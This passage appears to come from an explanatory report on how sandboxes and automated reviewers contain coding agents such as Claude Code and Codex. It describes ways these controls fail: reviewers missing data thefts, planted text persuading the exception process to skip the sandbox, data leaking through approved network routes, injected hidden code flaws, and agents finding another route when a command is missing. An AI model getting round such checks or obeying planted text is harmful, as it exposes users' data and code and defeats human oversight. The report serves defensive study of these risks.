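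A hard deny can fail, because the reviewer must first recognise the action as a data transfer of the kind it forbids, and an earlier version of the reviewer missed 5.7% of synthetic data thefts. A deny rule doesn't depend on a model's judgement, but it covers only what its author thought to include. In Ji and colleagues' benchmark, agents that were not trying to evade anything still found another way to make a change when a command was missing.

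If anyone can make an exception to a sandbox during a session, its protection still depends on who approves. In Claude Code, a separate process outside the sandbox decides whether to enforce the sandbox for each command. Anthropic acknowledges that persuasive planted text or a tired user's click could lead that process to run a command without the sandbox. The first version of Claude Cowork avoided this by running the whole agent inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer, where no component was authorized to grant an exception.

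Even without exceptions, a sandbox can leak data. Anthropic's *sandbox environments*, part of the Claude Code documentation, warns that this can happen through any network access the sandbox allows. An outside report revealed this problem in Claude Cowork, where data could leave through an Anthropic service that the product needs to work. Anthropic closed that route and now advises treating every approved address as permission to use everything available there.

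The project's code is also exposed, because the agent needs to write to it. If planted text leads the agent to add a hidden flaw, the sandbox will let it save the file, and the damage may come later, when somebody runs the program elsewhere. Claude Code's built-in sandbox restricts only shell commands. Its file tools and any connected outside tools run directly on the user's machine, unless the user runs all of Claude Code inside a container or virtual machine.

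Tighter limits would reduce exposure but make the agent less useful. In March, Anthropic described sandboxes as safe but high-maintenance, because users must configure each new capability. A developer whose agent can't download a package has an incentive to open the network further than the task requires. OpenAI's documentation therefore recommends narrow exceptions, such as access to one extra folder or permission to run one test command, and warns that broad ones can remove the boundary that Auto-review is supposed to guard.

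In late August, after the reported attack on auto mode, Willison (2026) endorsed the view that a sandbox with a restricted network and no personal credentials is the only safe way to run agents that might attract attackers. Anthropic's engineers hold a similar view of their own reviewer, describing auto mode in a footnote to the May article as "one layer of defense-in-depth inside a sandbox, not a substitute for one".

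Codex is designed to combine an automated reviewer with a sandbox. In Claude Code they are separate settings, so a session can start in auto mode with no sandbox to contain a harmful command that the reviewer misses.
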